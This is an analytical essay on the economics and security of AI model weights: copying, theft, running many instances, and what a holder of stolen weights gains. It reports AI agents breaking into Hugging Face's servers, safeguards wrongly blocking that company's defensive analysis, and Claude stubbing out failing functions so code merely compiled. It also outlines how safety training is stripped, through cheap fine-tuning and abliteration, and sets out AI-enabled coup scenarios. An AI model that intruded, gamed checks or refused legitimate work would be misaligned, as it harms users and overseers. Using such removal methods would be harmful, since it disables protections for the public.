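# Model Weights as a Copyable Asset: Can Power Built on Them Last?

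## What are model weights, and how do they differ from land, oil or an army?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model uses to turn an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists of a fairly short program and an enormous list of weights. The program specifies a long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers to multiply by. Developers use similar programs, and most of the difference between a strong model and a weak one is in the weights, which are stored on disk as an ordinary file.

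Companies spend billions of dollars producing model weights because having a much better model than anyone else may let them out-earn, out-research or out-fight their rivals. Power has usually rested on things that are hard to copy, such as territory, fuel and soldiers, but power based on weights may be easy to lose because the file is easy to copy. How easy depends on what the recipient gains from a copy and what the original owner still has afterwards.

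Training sets these numbers. The developer starts with random values, has the program predict the next fragment of a text, measures the error, and shifts every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After a very large number of such steps, the predictions become good. A later phase, post-training, adjusts the same numbers further, for instance with examples of good answers or with problems whose solutions a program can check. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in the *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped prepare, that gains in ability come increasingly from post-training and from letting a model use more computing power on each answer.

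Inference means running a trained model to get answers or work from it. A model is trained once, but inference takes computation every time. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American policy research organisation RAND, put the cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words, about four to every three words). The total is much higher because millions of people ask questions all day. Anthropic, which makes Claude, spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Of that, $2.38 billion went to serving customers and at least an estimated $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. The second figure includes some inference.

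### The file and the bill

The largest published weights are those of Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download and run). Its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, reports in *Kimi K3* that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, as weights are also called. At one byte (eight bits) per parameter, the file is 2.8 terabytes, or 22.4 trillion bits, and fits on a portable drive. A line that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) a second can transfer it in about 6.2 hours, and a ten-gigabit line in about 37 minutes.

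The actual file is smaller still, because Moonshot stores each weight in four bits, or half a byte. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, puts it at 1.56 terabytes, which cuts the two transfer times to roughly 3.5 hours and 21 minutes. Companies that don't release their weights rarely disclose how many parameters their models have, but RAND assumed in 2024 that the files of frontier models (those at or near the highest capability of their time) reached terabytes and would grow substantially.

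Producing such a file costs far more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took 246 million hours of work by Nvidia's H100 chip, 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and $490 million. One such chip would have needed about 28,000 years. Epoch AI warns that its figures for computing power rest largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague, so the estimate could be well off. But it is consistent with Epoch AI's wider data. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* keeps an updated chart of that data, which runs to July 2026 and still puts the most expensive run on record in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023.

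Even the cost of the final training run understates what developers spend to produce a model's weights, because they run many experiments first and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only some $500 million went to the final runs of released models. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they put the share at 22.6% and 12.3%. These estimates cover only three companies and have wide error margins. Much of the exploratory spending also buys knowledge that stays in researchers' heads and notes, so copying the weights doesn't transfer it. But the weights do reflect the choices developers made as a result of that exploration, so someone who copies them skips the failed experiments as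 well as the final run.

### Non-rival, and excludable up to a point

The usual starting point for the economics of goods like this is the work of the economist Paul Romer, who wanted to explain why new technology makes economies grow. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) sorts goods by two attributes. A good is rival if one person's use of it precludes another's, and non-rival if one person's use in no way limits anyone else's. A good is excludable if its owner can prevent others from using it. Rivalry depends on the nature of the good, while excludability depends on both technology and law and is a matter of degree. Romer's example of a non-rival but excludable good is the code of a computer program, which its owner can protect with a legal ban on copying or with encryption and copy protection.

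Rivalry and excludability often go together, because whoever physically holds a rival good can usually keep others from using it, but a good can have one without the other. *Are Nonconvexities Important for Understanding Growth?* (Romer, 1990) gives the example of a parking space at a shopping centre, which only one car can fill but nobody can cheaply reserve. Open pasture was similar until the law assigned it to owners.

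Weights can be treated as nonrival even though they are always stored on a physical disk, which is as rival as a barrel of oil. Romer answers the same objection about designs by noting that replicating a design costs a trivial amount compared with creating it. His argument holds whether replication is free or nearly free. He contrasts a design with a skill such as the ability to add, which lives in one person's head, so teaching a second person costs as much as teaching the first. An army consists mostly of such skills, so training another thousand soldiers costs about as much as training the last thousand.

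Algebra shows why this matters for the owner. Let F(A, X) be a firm's output, where X stands for the rival inputs, such as factories and workers, and A for the non-rival ones, such as designs. A firm that doubles its factories and workers can reuse the same design, so its output doubles. In general, F(A, λX) = λF(A, X) for any multiple λ. If a better design also raises output, a firm that enlarges both inputs gets more than a proportional increase: F(λA, λX) > λF(A, X). Romer's example is a maker of disk drives whose 10,000 hours of engineering yield a 20-megabyte drive. With a second factory and another hundred workers, the firm ships twice the storage with no further engineering. Had it put in 20,000 hours and got a 30-megabyte drive, two factories would ship three times the original amount.

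If competition pushes the price of a drive down to the cost of making one more, revenue covers the factory and the wages but not the engineering. Similarly, if ten firms held identical weights and competed freely, the price of an answer would fall toward the cost of the chips and electricity used to produce it, and whoever had paid for the training could not earn the money back. A private developer of weights therefore needs some power to exclude others from using them.

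That power is hard to keep, for reasons the American economist Kenneth Arrow had set out a generation earlier. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treats an invention as a piece of information. Without legal protection, the first buyer can reproduce the information at little or no cost and end the seller's monopoly. Buyers also cannot tell what the information is worth before seeing it, and have no reason to pay once they have seen it. The owner could use the information privately instead of selling it, but may not be the one who can exploit it best. Private use doesn't keep the information safe either, because any productive use reveals at least part of it, and employees take it with them when they change jobs. Arrow thought the law could give only partial protection, because it is so hard to say where one item of information ends and a similar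 one begins.

Weights fit this account only partly. No employee can memorise 2.8 trillion numbers, but the model's architecture (the structure of the calculation) is much smaller, and RAND notes that an engineer can carry it out of a company in their head. Most stolen know-how requires somebody competent to apply it, whereas a thief can run weights without understanding them. Besides the weights, RAND lists only two requirements: computing power for inference, and the architecture, which a thief might infer from the structure of the weights.

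Developers also avoid much of Arrow's problem of sale by keeping the weights on their own machines and selling the model's answers. A customer can try the product before spending much and never receives the weights. Arrow's point about use still applies, because every answer reveals a little about the model.

Paid access of this kind is a more ordinary economic good than the weights. It resembles what Romer calls a club good, such as the right to swim in a pool, which is easy to restrict and which many people can share until it gets crowded. Anthropic's filing, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, describes a business in which "customer demand exceeds available compute", and under that condition customers' queries compete with one another.

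| Asset | Rival or not | Excludable by what means | What the owner loses when it is taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Rival | Title, fences, courts, armed force | The land and all that it yields |
| Oil | Rival, and gone once burnt | Control of wells, tanks and ships | The barrels |
| An army | Rival: troops in one place are missing from another | Command, pay, loyalty | The force itself, which may change sides |
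| A secret formula | Non-rival | Secrecy, contracts with staff, trade-secret law | Sole knowledge of it; production carries on |
| A weights file | Non-rival | Access controls, encryption, law | The lead over whoever has the copy; the model still runs |
| Paid access to a served model | Partly rival: each answer occupies chips | Accounts, payment, the power to cut a user off | Chip time and fees, until the owner closes the account |

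### What the owner keeps and what the owner loses

The entries in the last column of the table change in kind halfway down. Somebody who seizes an oilfield deprives the former owner of it, but a company whose trade secret is stolen can go on using it. Romer noticed how poorly the word "theft" fits the second kind of case when he collected newspaper reports about trade secrets. Two former employees of the chemical company Du Pont had threatened to reveal how it made the fibre Lycra, and asked for $10 million. Other cases concerned chip designs at Intel and drawings of turbine blades at General Electric, which had spent more than $200 million on the blades' design. The extortionists evidently thought that Du Pont would pay a good deal to remain the only firm that knew its process.

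Model weights are non-rival in Romer's sense, since one party's use of them doesn't prevent another's. But a theft can still destroy the advantage of being the only one to have them. Suppose running a certain model is worth v a year to its owner, whoever else has it, and being the only one to run it is worth a further m. Before a theft, the owner gets v + m a year. Afterwards, the owner and the thief each get v, and neither gets m. If v is larger than m, the two together are better off than the owner was alone. This is why Arrow could say that difficulty in keeping information private helps to spread what already exists, whatever it does to the incentive to produce more. A hospital that uses a model to read scans loses little when another hospital gets the same model, but for a company or state that counts on being ahead, m may be most of the value.

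In a direct contest, even v can shrink. A model that is good at finding software flaws is worth more to an attacker when the defender lacks it, because a defender with the same model can find and repair those flaws first. The attacker's model then works as well as before but achieves less.

A convenient measure of a developer's lead is the number of months a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. A thief who steals the leader's best model and gets it running cuts that lead to about zero for whatever the model can do. The leader still has its chips, its customers and any better model it is training.

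A copy of model weights also differs from seized territory in that nobody can take it back. A state can reconquer a province, and the police can return a stolen car. But if the police find a disk of stolen weights, returning it gives the owner nothing they lacked, and the police cannot show that the thief kept no other copy. According to RAND, by 2024 at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once its weights are public.

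Unlike the theft of a physical object, copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never find out. RAND notes that files of several terabytes are easier to monitor than small ones, and that a network line running at full capacity for six hours ought to attract notice. But a thief could send the same 2.8 terabytes at a hundredth of that speed, ten megabits a second, and finish in about 26 days. Whether a developer would notice the slower transfer depends on how well it guards its systems. If it doesn't notice, it will keep setting its prices, or a government its strategy, based on a lead that no longer exists.

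Power here means being able to do what others cannot, or being able to deny others that ability. A capability that everyone has may make everyone richer, but it gives no one power over others. A developer that sells access keeps both kinds of power, because it can reserve its best model for itself and refuse customers. For example, Anthropic banned accounts that had misused Claude, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. It could do so because Claude runs on systems the company oversees. Such a ban would not stop someone who has the weights file, and the developer cannot see what they do with their copy.

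Users can even be denied a closed model by accident. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts published models. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, including Claude, but according to CBS News, their safeguards misclassified the analysis as an attempted attack and blocked it. Hugging Face instead investigated with open-weight models, which no outside company could switch off.

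## How does copying multiply the power of whoever holds the weights?

A developer can copy its weights onto thousands of machines and give each one a different task. Romer's disk-drive maker could reuse its design in a second factory, but it needed another hundred workers to do so. Model weights are a design that also does the work, so a developer that wants more output adds chips and electricity instead of people.

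Educating an engineer takes about two decades, and the engineer then works on one job at a time. A trained model can work on as many jobs at once as there are chips to run it. Each instance (a running copy with its own task) costs only the computing needed to run it.

### How many copies can one developer run?

The number of instances, N, comes from a division:

N = C / c

C is the computing power available for inference. One instance uses computing power c, which is the number of tokens it produces each second multiplied by the computation each token takes.

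OpenAI is a convenient example because it has disclosed how much electrical power its chips draw. From that disclosure, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company had the computing power of 1.74 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. Roughly half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to inference, so C is about 870,000 H100-equivalents.

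OpenAI doesn't publish how much compute it uses per token, so this estimate of c uses a stand-in, Kimi K2.6, an earlier open-weight model from Moonshot AI with a trillion weights. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* (2026) estimates, after fitting its calculation to real test runs, that a rack of 72 linked Nvidia GB200 chips can run Kimi K2.6 at about 400,000 tokens a second, for requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. It assumes that users want at least 35 tokens a second, and at that speed one rack can run about 11,400 instances at once. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts one GB200 as 2.53 H100s, so a rack equals 182 H100s. OpenAI's inference share is then about 4,800 racks, enough to run about 55 million instances.

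That figure applies to short chats. To produce each token, the chips must read the weights from memory (about 500 gigabytes for Kimi K2.6), but a rack reads them once for a whole batch of conversations, so one loaded file serves thousands of instances. Each conversation also has its own record of everything the model has read so far, and the chips must read that record for every new token. An agent, a model that works through a long task by itself, builds up a long record. Epoch AI's total for all the world's GB200 and newer GB300 chips falls from 20 billion tokens a second to 6 billion, and then to 500 million, as the input grows. The table applies the same proportions to OpenAI's racks.

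| Input per request | Tokens per second per rack | Instances per rack | Instances on 870,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens (chat) | 400,000 | 11,400 | 55 million |
| 25,000 tokens (average coding agent) | 120,000 | 3,400 | 16 million |
| 128,000 tokens (long coding session) | 10,000 | 290 | 1.4 million |

Several assumptions push these numbers up. The table assumes the chips do nothing else, day and night, but they were also serving around a billion users. It also converts OpenAI's older chips to GB200s using only their specifications. And Kimi K2.6 is probably much smaller than OpenAI's best models. OpenAI charges 7.5 times as much per token for GPT-5.5, its flagship of April 2026, as Moonshot charges for Kimi K2.6. If half of OpenAI's price is profit and Moonshot sells at cost, as Epoch AI guesses, a GPT-5.5 token takes nearly four times as much computing, and the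 middle row drops to about 4.4 million. However, OpenAI has committed to spending about three times as much on computing in 2026 as in 2025, which would raise the numbers.

The number of workers one instance matches depends on the measure. At 35 tokens a second, an instance produces about 3 million tokens in 24 hours. People think at roughly 380 words a minute, which Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* converts to 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so by that measure one instance matches about a dozen people. But GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of 2025, needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for programming tasks that take a person an hour. Measured by the tokens needed for those tasks, an instance matches between 0.4 and 4 people.

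Epoch AI combined the two measures for OpenAI's smaller 2025 fleet, using an estimate that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. It estimated that this output equaled the work of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% range of 400,000 to 300 million, counting only tasks GPT-5 could already do. Dividing the same computing power by a common estimate of what a human brain uses gives about 100,000. These results differ so much that they indicate little more than a rough scale. But even 100,000 is about ten times the combined staff of the frontier AI companies, which Epoch AI puts at around 10,000.

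Amodei, who heads Anthropic, expects in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the resources used to train a model could also run millions of instances of it. He is writing about systems that can do long tasks as a good employee would. Grok 4's training gives a rough check. If its 246 million H100-hours were spread over 100 days, the run occupied about 100,000 chips. Epoch AI's figure of 7 million AI workers on 480,000 H100-equivalents is about 15 per chip, so those 100,000 chips could run 1.5 million. This assumes Grok 4 runs as efficiently as GPT-5. A developer that rented its training chips would also have to keep paying for them, but that money shouldn't be hard to raise if the model is as useful as Amodei expects.

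### Firms and rulers that need fewer people

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) that people focus on how smart one AI will be and overlook the consequences of its being digital. Growing companies usually struggle to hire and train enough people they trust to do the work, but a company whose best engineer is a model could run as many copies of it as its chips allow.

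Copying also changes which skills are worth paying for. Grok 4's estimated training cost of $490 million comes to about $330 per instance if it is spread over 1.5 million instances. No company could put every employee through medical school and law school in case the knowledge proved useful, but a developer that pays once to train a model in a skill gets that skill in every instance.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) apply this reasoning to politics in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Even dictators today rely on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders, stall or warn the other side. They warn that a small group, or one person, could take power even in an established democracy by using AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack. They identify leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most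 likely plotters. If insiders could do this in secret, that is also a reason to limit how much AI companies may hide.

Human checks on a ruler would probably disappear unevenly. Instances could replace censors, analysts and planners well before they could replace riot police, whose work is physical. Until armed robots or drones took over that work, a ruler would still depend on some people with guns, who could change sides. The argument that copying removes human checks is strongest for cyberattack and surveillance, where the whole job happens on computers.

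### What copies were doing in 2026

At any given moment in August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform for research and engineering, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. On Epoch AI's scale, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development but works fully on its own in none of it.

The best-documented single project is smaller. Jarred Sumner wrote Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, in a language called Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), he describes how he used Claude to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, a language that prevents many of the memory errors that had plagued Bun. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he is not a neutral source.

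Sumner ran about 50 workflows over 11 days in May. Each workflow was a loop in which one instance wrote code, two looked for faults and a fourth applied the corrections. At the peak, four workflows ran at once with 16 instances each, 64 in all. The new version passed Bun's whole test suite on all six platforms before he merged it. Willison (2026) later found convincing traces of the Rust version in the copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on his computer.

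The bill was about $165,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. At 2,000 hours a year and the $50 to $100 an hour that Epoch AI assumes for a software engineer, they would have cost $300,000 to $600,000. So the copies saved perhaps half to three-quarters of the money and about 97% of the time, which probably matters more to a company in a race.

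Computing power hardly limited the work. The instances wrote 690 million tokens in 11 days, about what 21 of them would produce running nonstop at 35 tokens a second. But when Sumner first ran the workflow on all 1,448 files, instances sharing one copy of the code began undoing one another's changes within about two minutes. Giving each instance its own copy would have filled the disk, so he settled on four copies and banned the commands that caused the trouble. For most of the 11 days, he read the output himself and had Claude adjust the loops when something went wrong.

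### Copies make the same mistakes

Instances of one model share any flaws in their weights, whereas a hundred human engineers have different educations, so one may notice what another overlooks.

The Bun port gives examples of this but doesn't show how often it happens. When Sumner asked for every part of the code to compile (to pass the language's automatic checks), Claude replaced the functions that failed with empty placeholders, so the code compiled but did nothing useful. Claude also began to write long comments justifying its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing instances to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem was gone within a few hours. With human contractors, he would have had to persuade each of them. A correction to the instructions that instances share reaches all of them at once, just as a flaw in the weights does.

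Instances of one model can also catch one another's errors if they start from different information. Sumner's reviewers saw only the changed code, not the reasoning of the instance that wrote it, and he told them to assume the code was wrong. They found faults in code that compiled and looked plausible, including a bug that would have freed the same memory twice.

Running many copies also gives more chances to succeed, because a model usually picks its words partly at random and can take a different route on each attempt. In his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes a paper on computer worms driven by AI agents, in which if a machine resists one instance, others keep trying until one gets in.

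A small calculation separates the two kinds of error. Suppose that a model's weights mislead every instance on a share s of tasks, and that on the rest a single instance succeeds with probability p. If k instances try independently, and somebody can tell which attempt worked, the chance of success is

(1 − s) × (1 − (1 − p)^k)

If the chance of a failure shared by every instance is s = 0.1, and each instance otherwise succeeds independently with probability p = 0.6, one instance succeeds 54% of the time and at least one of five succeeds 89% of the time. Even a thousand instances can't raise this above 90%, because extra copies make up for random failures but not shared ones.

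The calculation also assumes that success is easy to recognise. An intruder knows whether a break-in worked, and Sumner had a test suite with more than a million checks. A war plan or a merger has no such test, and a decision-maker learns little more from a hundred instances that recommend the same one than from a single instance.

Because instances of a model share the same weights, an adversary who finds an input that misleads one can use it against all of them. If a ruler replaced officials with instances of one model, they would all refuse illegal orders or all obey them, depending on how the model was trained. With human officials, the ruler can expect some to refuse and others to obey.

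### Supervision and the physical world

Instances make mistakes, so people have to check their work, and the number of useful instances depends on supervisors as well as chips. If H supervisors can each oversee r instances, the useful number is the smaller of C/c and H × r. Sumner oversaw 64 instances at the peak. At that ratio, Anthropic's 30,000 agents would need about 470 supervisors, and the 16 million instances in the middle row of the table would need 250,000.

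Developers are trying to raise r. Anthropic screens every action on its platform before an agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A model that can work longer before it goes wrong also needs less watching. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR, an organisation that measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. For Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, that length was at least 16 hours.

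OpenAI's experience is less encouraging. The investor Tomasz Tunguz reports that people still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the company's agents completed successfully. He also reports that a 40-fold rise in spending on computing produced only three times as many hours of work.

Even perfect instances would speed up only the work they can do. Engineers know the relationship as Amdahl's law. If copies do a fraction f of a job n times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

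1 / ((1 − f) + f / n)

With f = 0.9, a thousand copies give a factor of 9.9, and a million copies still give just under 10. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. It also says Anthropic expects that a company of 100 people could one day do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. On the simplest reading of the law, people could do no more than 1% of the work to reach the lower figure, and no more than 0.1% to reach the higher one.

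Some of the remaining work can't be sped up at all. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* repeats Anthropic's examples, which include learning what a drug does over decades of use and holding an election before the constitution allows it. Amodei expects instances to work 10 to 100 times faster than people, but he also says the physical world or the software they use may slow them down. A state with millions of instances could therefore write attack software much sooner than it could build submarines.

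### The advantage goes to whoever has the chips

If two parties hold the same weights, c is the same for both, and the number of instances each can run depends only on C. A university with a single GB200 rack could run about 3,400 instances of a Kimi-sized coding agent, compared with the 16 million calculated for OpenAI. A thief with the file but few chips would be closer to the university's number. In *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023*, the researcher Carl Shulman similarly said that anyone with a piece of software can copy it freely, but how much hardware they have depends on how much they spend.

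Rich organisations could always hire more people, but good engineers were scarce and each new one took time to become useful. Copying a model avoids both limits, so an advantage in chips becomes an advantage in labour almost at once. Chips can also accumulate much faster than staff. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025.

Copying increases the quantity of work a model can do much more than the quality. If a model misunderstands a problem, so will every copy, and a rival with a better model and fewer chips may still win where the task needs insight more than labour. Copying also gives no lasting edge over a rival that has the same weights and as many chips, since that rival can copy just as fast.

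The companies with the best-known models mostly rent their chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others. Together with xAI, they used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. A smaller holder of good weights can also rent chips, which narrows its gap with larger holders as long as there are chips to spare. But demand for tokens seems to be growing about tenfold a year, and the world's capacity to produce them only 3.4-fold.

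Patel, whose argument Clark summarises, expects better models to make chips more expensive, because each chip will generate more revenue. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 an hour for an H100-equivalent in 2024. If one such chip could do everything a software engineer does, firms that now pay engineers $50 to $100 an hour would bid up the rent. Holders of weights with little money could then run fewer copies, and developers that rent chips would pay the chips' owners much of what they earn from copying.

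## What can someone do with a copied model, and what do they still lack?

Unlike the developer's paying customers, someone with a copy of the weights and a few chips can run the model without the developer monitoring or banning them, use it as much as their hardware allows, and keep running it after the developer retires it.

The holder can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training briefly on a small set of new examples to shift the weights toward a new task. Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* notes that companies can adapt Kimi K3 with their private data and build specialised tools around it. Some developers also sell fine-tuning of closed models, but they see the customer's examples and decide which ones to allow.

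A third advantage is being able to examine the model's internals. A researcher can trace which numbers inside it produced an answer and search for inputs that make it misbehave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may study open-weight models to find flaws in similar closed ones, whose providers would notice direct probing. Someone who stole a closed model could practise on an exact copy, then use what they found against the owner's customers.

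### Removing the safeguards

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many also run separate programs on their own servers to screen questions and answers. Someone who copies the weights gets the trained refusals but not the screening programs, and the refusals are easy to remove.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews several experiments. In one, researchers spent under $200 on computing to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, which Meta published in 2023. Another team undid safety training with about a hundred examples. Safety training is easy to undo because it mostly changes how a model responds and leaves its knowledge in place. A method called abliteration requires no retraining. The user finds the internal signal that accompanies a refusal and edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce it. Hugging Face lists more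 than 8,000 models under the word "abliterated", according to CBS News.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that keeping weights closed doesn't solve the problem, because researchers also removed the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its paid fine-tuning service. But OpenAI can screen the examples customers submit and withdraw an altered model, which it couldn't do if the model were running from a copy on someone else's machine.

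Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start seems to work better than adding safeguards or removing the knowledge later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which developers filtered text about biological hazards out of the training data. The resulting model was more than ten times as resistant to learning that material through fine-tuning as models with safeguards added later. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken the best methods for removing knowledge after training, and a user can sometimes restore missing knowledge by putting it in the prompt.

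A developer that never intends to publish its weights has less reason to filter dangerous material out of the training data, since it can rely on screening requests and outputs. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without that screening, so a stolen closed model may be more dangerous than a published one of equal ability.

### The hardware for one copy

To answer at a useful speed, a model's weights have to fit in the fast memory of its accelerators, the chips that do the calculations. Kimi K3 uses only 16 of its 896 "experts" (specialised blocks of weights) for each token, but different tokens need different experts, so all of them must be in memory. At one byte per weight, the file is 2,800 gigabytes, so the holder needs at least 10 accelerators with 288 gigabytes each, or 15 with 192 gigabytes each. Neither count includes memory for the record of each conversation.

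Moonshot's four-bit file of 1.56 terabytes lowers the minimum to 6 and 9 chips, but in practice people use more. AMD (2026) tested the model on eight of its 288-gigabyte chips and calculates that the weights and a single million-token conversation would fill about 71% of their memory. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the team behind vLLM, a free program for running models, recommends eight Nvidia B300 chips as the easiest setup and gives 16 as the minimum for the older B200.

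SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* (2026) puts the rent for a B300 at $2.26 to $3.00 an hour. Eight of them cost $18 to $24 an hour, or about $160,000 to $210,000 a year. Running the model on them for a single day would cost less than $600.

Someone willing to wait could run a copied model without accelerators. Featherless, a hosting company, calculates that a server with ordinary memory could produce at most 11 tokens a second, because it would have to read about 52 gigabytes of weights for each token. That might be fast enough for a job left running overnight.

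### A service for a million users

The number of accelerators needed to serve the public, G, depends on how much people use the model:

G = U × T × p / (86,400 × r)

U is the number of daily users, T is the number of tokens each user uses per day, p is the ratio of peak to average demand, and r is the number of tokens one accelerator processes per second. A day has 86,400 seconds.

Suppose a million people each ask ten questions a day, with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output per question, and demand at the busiest time is twice the average. Then T, the number of tokens each person uses per day, is 90,000, and the service must handle about 2.1 million tokens a second at its peak.

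Measurements of r for Kimi K3 vary by a factor of about 65. SemiAnalysis measured 6,083 tokens a second per B300 on coding tasks. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, reports 198,000 tokens a minute, or 3,300 a second, on the newer GB300. Lambda, another such company, got 1,492 tokens a second from 16 B200 chips running 32 requests at once, or 93 per chip. The table prices all three at SemiAnalysis's rents for a B300.

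| Measurement | Tokens per second per accelerator | Accelerators for a million users | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, B300 | 6,083 | 340 | $7 million to $9 million |
| CoreWeave, GB300 | 3,300 | 630 | $12 million to $17 million |
| Lambda, B200 | 93 | 22,000 | $440 million to $590 million |

Part of the gap comes from the workload. Coding agents resend mostly the same text at every step, so a server that has saved its earlier calculations can avoid reprocessing most of it. Lambda's test was also small and probably not tuned for volume. A competent operator would likely get results closer to the first two rows, though ordinary chat may not reuse as much text as coding does.

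Moonshot AI charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so serving the same million users at its list price would cost about $142 million a year. A skilled operator with a copy of the weights could serve them for a fraction of that, but someone who just multiplied Lambda's setup would pay three or four times as much as a Moonshot customer.

### What else the file leaves out

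Much of that skill is in the serving software. Most of Kimi K3's layers keep a fixed-size summary of the conversation, which they overwrite at every token. A server can reuse its work on a shared prompt only if it saved the summary at the right moment, so the vLLM team redesigned part of its program to do this. The team's partner also trained a small helper model that drafts several tokens for Kimi K3 to check, which raised single-user speed from 118 to 370 tokens a second.

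Because Moonshot published the model, anyone can use this work. Umans, a hosting company, explains in *Kimi K3 from day zero* that it served the model on release day without Moonshot's help. It needed only the public file, its existing servers and the free software. A thief with an unpublished model would have to write the software alone or steal it too, since asking for help would reveal the theft.

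A useful product also needs a harness, the software around a model that determines what it can read, remember and do. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026) points out that one developer could use an open model to run a scam-call operation while another uses the same model for a nurse-advice line. Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and supports open models, thinks power is moving from the model to the harness.

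A copied model doesn't come with customers either, and a lower price may not attract many. *State of AI* (2026) analysed 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to many models. Across models, a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. This compares different models, and better ones tend to cost more, so it probably understates how much use an identical copy would gain at a lower price. But a thief could hardly tell customers that the copy was identical.

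A copied model doesn't update itself, and whoever copies it doesn't get the people who made it. *Old Moats for New Models*, by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, compares training a model to a craft, because engineers learn by trial and error which designs and settings work.

Even a model's maker can lack the computing power to serve more customers. Moonshot stopped taking new consumer subscriptions for this reason on 19 July 2026, eight days before it released Kimi K3's weights. Yicai, a Chinese business news site, carried the announcement, and its reporter 吕 (2026) covered the release in *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计*.

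### Who profits when a design is easy to copy

David Teece's 1986 paper *Profiting from Technological Innovation* explains why inventors often lose the profits from their inventions. To make money from an invention, a company also needs things such as factories, distribution and repair services, which Teece called complementary assets. An inventor has time to build or hire these assets if the law or secrecy protects the invention well, but if rivals can copy it easily, the profit tends to go to whoever already owns the assets that are hard to get.

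*Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, Teece's revised version of the paper, uses the CAT scanner as its main example. The British company EMI invented the scanner and brought it to the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed a lot of training and servicing to use such a complex machine, and EMI was slow to provide them. General Electric and Technicare already had sales staff and service networks, and could take an EMI scanner apart and copy its essential features. By 1978 EMI had lost its lead. In 1979, the year its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared the Nobel Prize, the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI to sell itself to a rescuer.

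Weights are even easier to copy than a scanner, so Teece's argument suggests that a leak would mostly benefit companies with chips, serving software and customers, possibly including the original owner. Azoulay and colleagues expect a few large companies to dominate AI because of such advantages, although they also think secrecy protects the pioneers fairly well. A leak would remove much of that secrecy but leave the companies' other advantages.

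Chips fit Teece's theory imperfectly. He thought general-purpose equipment gave its owners little power because anyone could buy it, and AI chips are general-purpose in that they can run any model. But he made an exception for capacity in fixed supply, and chips are scarce enough in 2026 to qualify. If they became plentiful, their owners would lose much of this advantage, while a company with a popular harness might keep its customers.

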